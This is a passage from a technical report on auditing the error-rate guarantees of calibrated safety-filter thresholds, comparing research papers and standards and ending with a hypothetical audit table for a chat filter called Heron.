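*ShiftGuard* distinguishes three numbers that readers easily confuse: the target risk, the upper bound from the calibration set and the error rate on the test set. In one experiment, the target was that at most 5% of accepted images should be misclassified. The chosen threshold accepted 846 calibration images, of which 15 were misclassified, and the upper bound was 4.0%. On the test set it accepted 8,482 images, of which 174 (2.05%) were misclassified. A data sheet with only one of these numbers could give the risk as 5%, 4% or 2%. The 5% is the operator's requirement, the 4.0% is the certified upper bound, and the 2.05% is the best estimate of the actual risk.

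A certificate can still be valid when the test rate is above the budget. If a certified threshold has a realised false-positive rate of 4.8% and the budget is 5%, a test on 1,000 harmless cases will exceed 5% about 35% of the time through test noise alone. The realised rate itself can also be above the budget, because a tolerance of 10% allows this in one calibration in ten. A high test rate is evidence of a broken assumption only when it would be very unlikely under test and calibration noise combined, which Gao's beta-binomial calculation can check.

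A test rate below the budget also does not guarantee that the filter's realised rate is below it. A filter with a realised rate of 5.5% will pass a 5% limit in about 36% of tests on 500 cases. If a team runs three such tests on separate samples and reports the best one, the chance of a pass is about 73%.

A test can support a claim by itself if the upper confidence limit, and not just the measured rate, is below the budget. The threshold must have been fixed beforehand, and the auditor must have used the test set only once. If a team adjusts the threshold after a disappointing test and scores the same cases again, those cases become part of the calibration set, and the team needs new test cases. Gao adds that a low test rate can't rule out a difference between the calibration data and the cases the detector will process in use.

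### Repeating the calibration

A single calibration gives only one threshold, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how often the rule fails. The auditor has to draw many calibration sets, apply the same rule to each and count how often the detector exceeds its stated error rate. This takes very little computation once the detector has scored every case, because only the threshold changes. Zhou and Wang recommend releasing these scores so that other people can repeat the audit without the detector.

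Suppose the auditor runs 50 independent calibrations and sees no violations. If the violation rate is v, the chance of this is (1 − v)⁵⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$v=1-0.05^{1/50}=5.8\%.$$

With 95% confidence, the violation rate is therefore at most 5.8%. That supports a tolerance of 10% but not one of 5%. With 29 clean trials, the limit would be just under 10%.

Independent trials are hard to come by. Repeated splits of one data set reuse the same cases, so the interval measures only the noise from running a limited number of splits. An operator with plenty of harmless traffic can do better. Ten thousand harmless conversations provide 50 separate calibration sets of 200, and the auditor can measure all 50 thresholds on one large test set. (The noise of that test set is then common to all 50 results.)

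NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* similarly distinguishes a language model's benchmark accuracy, which is its accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from its generalized accuracy, which is its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from the choice of benchmark questions, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population. A violation rate from repeated splits corresponds to benchmark accuracy.

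For a false-positive budget, the auditor can calculate the result of the random-split control before running it. Suppose the rule leaves a calibration scores above the threshold, and b flags are the fewest that would put the test set over budget. The test set is over budget exactly when no more than a of the a + b highest scores in the combined data belong to calibration cases. With n calibration cases, M test cases and no ties, the probability of this is

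$$\sum_{j=0}^{a}\frac{\binom{a+b}{j}\binom{n+M-a-b}{n-j}}{\binom{n+M}{n}}.$$

For example, with 1,000 calibration cases, a 5% budget and a 5% tolerance, the umbrella algorithm sets the threshold so that 38 calibration scores lie above it. A test on 2,000 cases exceeds the budget if it produces 101 or more flags. The formula gives a 7.3% chance of this, whatever the detector or the data.

The expected violation rate of 7.3% is higher than the 5% tolerance because the tolerance applies to the realised risk, while the count of violations also includes test noise. An auditor who compared the two directly could wrongly suspect an error. But a measured rate far from 7.3% would point to a bug or many tied scores. Selective risk has no such formula, so the auditor has to compare the random-split control with the tolerance and allow for test noise.

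In addition to the random splits, the auditor should run splits that hold out whole groups, such as customers, attack methods or prompt templates. The calibration and test sets should be the same sizes in both versions, so that a difference in violation rates comes from the grouping. The report should name the groups that caused the violations, since an operator may know whether those groups are likely to become more common.

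An audit should state how it counts runs that return no threshold. *ShiftGuard* reports the error rate of such a run as undefined, never as zero. Zhou and Wang count the run as accepting nothing and having no violation, which matches the guarantee. Suppose a certified rule returns a threshold in 40 of 100 calibrations, and 4 of those thresholds exceed the budget. The violation rate is 4% across all calibrations, which is within a 10% tolerance, but 10% among the returned thresholds. The audit should report both rates and the number of runs that returned no threshold.

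The report should also include the average and largest excess among violations, along with the detection rate (for a false-positive budget) or the acceptance rate (for selective risk). Tehabsim and colleagues recommend giving the detection rate for each family of attacks.

### How the recommendations compare

The four research papers each cover a different part of the audit. Zhou and Wang ask how reliable the rule is, but a team could follow their advice fully on curated prompts and still be badly wrong about real users. Tehabsim and colleagues ask for the realised false-positive rate on realistic traffic, which would catch that mistake, but they do not ask for a tolerance or repeated calibration. Gao's procedure is the most thorough about what an alarm means and when to freeze each choice. Because it calibrates only once, it produces an upper bound and a test rate but no violation rate.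 *ShiftGuard* keeps the target, bound and test result separate.

Among official documents, the ISO/IEC standard comes closest to dealing with thresholds. Testers must report the threshold they used and any different threshold recommended for the intended application. They should make any adjustments to the threshold before collecting data. The standard discourages single-number summaries, including the area under the ROC curve (AUC), unless the tester derives an overall figure from operational factors such as the costs of errors. But its list of mandatory details omits the rule used to choose the threshold. It is also inconsistent about uncertainty, because one section requires testers to estimate it while the reporting table makes it optional. ISO/IEC says the standard is due for revision.

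Guidance on AI evaluation mostly covers measuring what models can do. NIST recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. That would be good advice for thresholds too, but NIST's summary discusses accuracy on benchmarks and does not mention thresholds. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft guide that covers only automated benchmark tests. NIST expects to publish voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

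*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators who grade answers automatically check the grades against human judgements on a representative sample. Calibration labels assigned by a language model need the same check. The document does not cover a safety filter's threshold, because it excludes both the testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results.

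The network also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that differences in the results come only from the factors under study, not from flaws in the method. External validity means that the results carry over to real conditions. These requirements are general and not specifically about thresholds, but a strict reader could apply them to one. An error rate measured on the data used to choose the threshold arguably lacks internal validity, and one measured only on curated prompts lacks external validity. A developer who writes "threshold set for 5% false positives" would have to work this out on their own.

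### An example report

Heron is a hypothetical filter that reads customer-service chats for twelve companies. It flags chats in which someone seems to be trying to take over another person's account, and a reviewer then reads them. Its vendor advertises it in one line: "Guaranteed false-positive rate below 5%, with an AUC of 0.92." An audit report on Heron could look like this.

| Item | Finding |
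|---|---|
| Error and budget | False-positive rate, at most 5% |
| Unit | One conversation, flagged if any message scores above the threshold |
| Population | Harmless English conversations at the twelve companies, October 2026 |
| Detector | Version 3.1, frozen on 2 November; flags scores strictly above 0.71 |
| Harmless data | 1,000 conversations for calibration and 2,000 for testing, split at random; one per customer, about 250 per company; none used in development |
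| Labels | Two reviewers read every conversation |
| Rule | Umbrella algorithm, 5% tolerance; 38 calibration conversations above the threshold |
| Upper confidence bound | 4.95%, at 95% confidence |
| Test result | 84 of 2,000 flagged, or 4.2% (95% interval 3.4–5.2%) |
| Worst company | A bank, with 25 of 167 flagged, or 15% (interval 10–21%) |
| Detection | 236 of 400 planted attacks caught, or 59%; for the worst of eight attack types, 9 of 50, or 18% (interval 9–31%) |
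| Random-split control | Over budget in 13 of 200 splits, or 6.5% (interval 3.5–10.9%; calculated value 7.3%); average excess 0.4 points |
| Split by company | Calibrated on four companies and tested on eight: over budget in 248 of all 495 possible splits, or 50%; average excess 0.9 points; the bank was in the test set every time |
| No threshold returned | Never |
| Not covered | New companies, other languages, and any change to Heron or to the chat service |

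The vendor's numbers are accurate, but "guaranteed" leaves out the tolerance, under which one calibration in twenty may end with a rate above 5%. The test on its own doesn't show that the rate is below 5%, since its interval extends to 5.2%. The calibration set supports the claim, but only while the traffic stays the same. Heron also misses 41% of the planted attacks at this threshold, which the AUC doesn't show.

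The split by company matters most to a company thinking of buying Heron. The 50% has no interval because the auditor ran every possible split, but it still depends on only twelve companies, and essentially on one of them. The auditor can say that the guarantee does not extend to new customers and that another bank should be especially careful, but should not tell a new customer that its chance of exceeding the budget is 50%.

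The existing bank also has a problem, although the guarantee for the twelve companies together still holds. If the bank has 10,000 harmless conversations a month, its reviewers should expect about 1,500 false alarms, rather than the 500 they might have planned for based on the advertised rate. The bank's 250 or so labelled conversations are enough to certify a separate, stricter threshold for its own traffic. To test that threshold, the auditor would need to collect fresh conversations from the bank and measure again how many attacks Heron catches.
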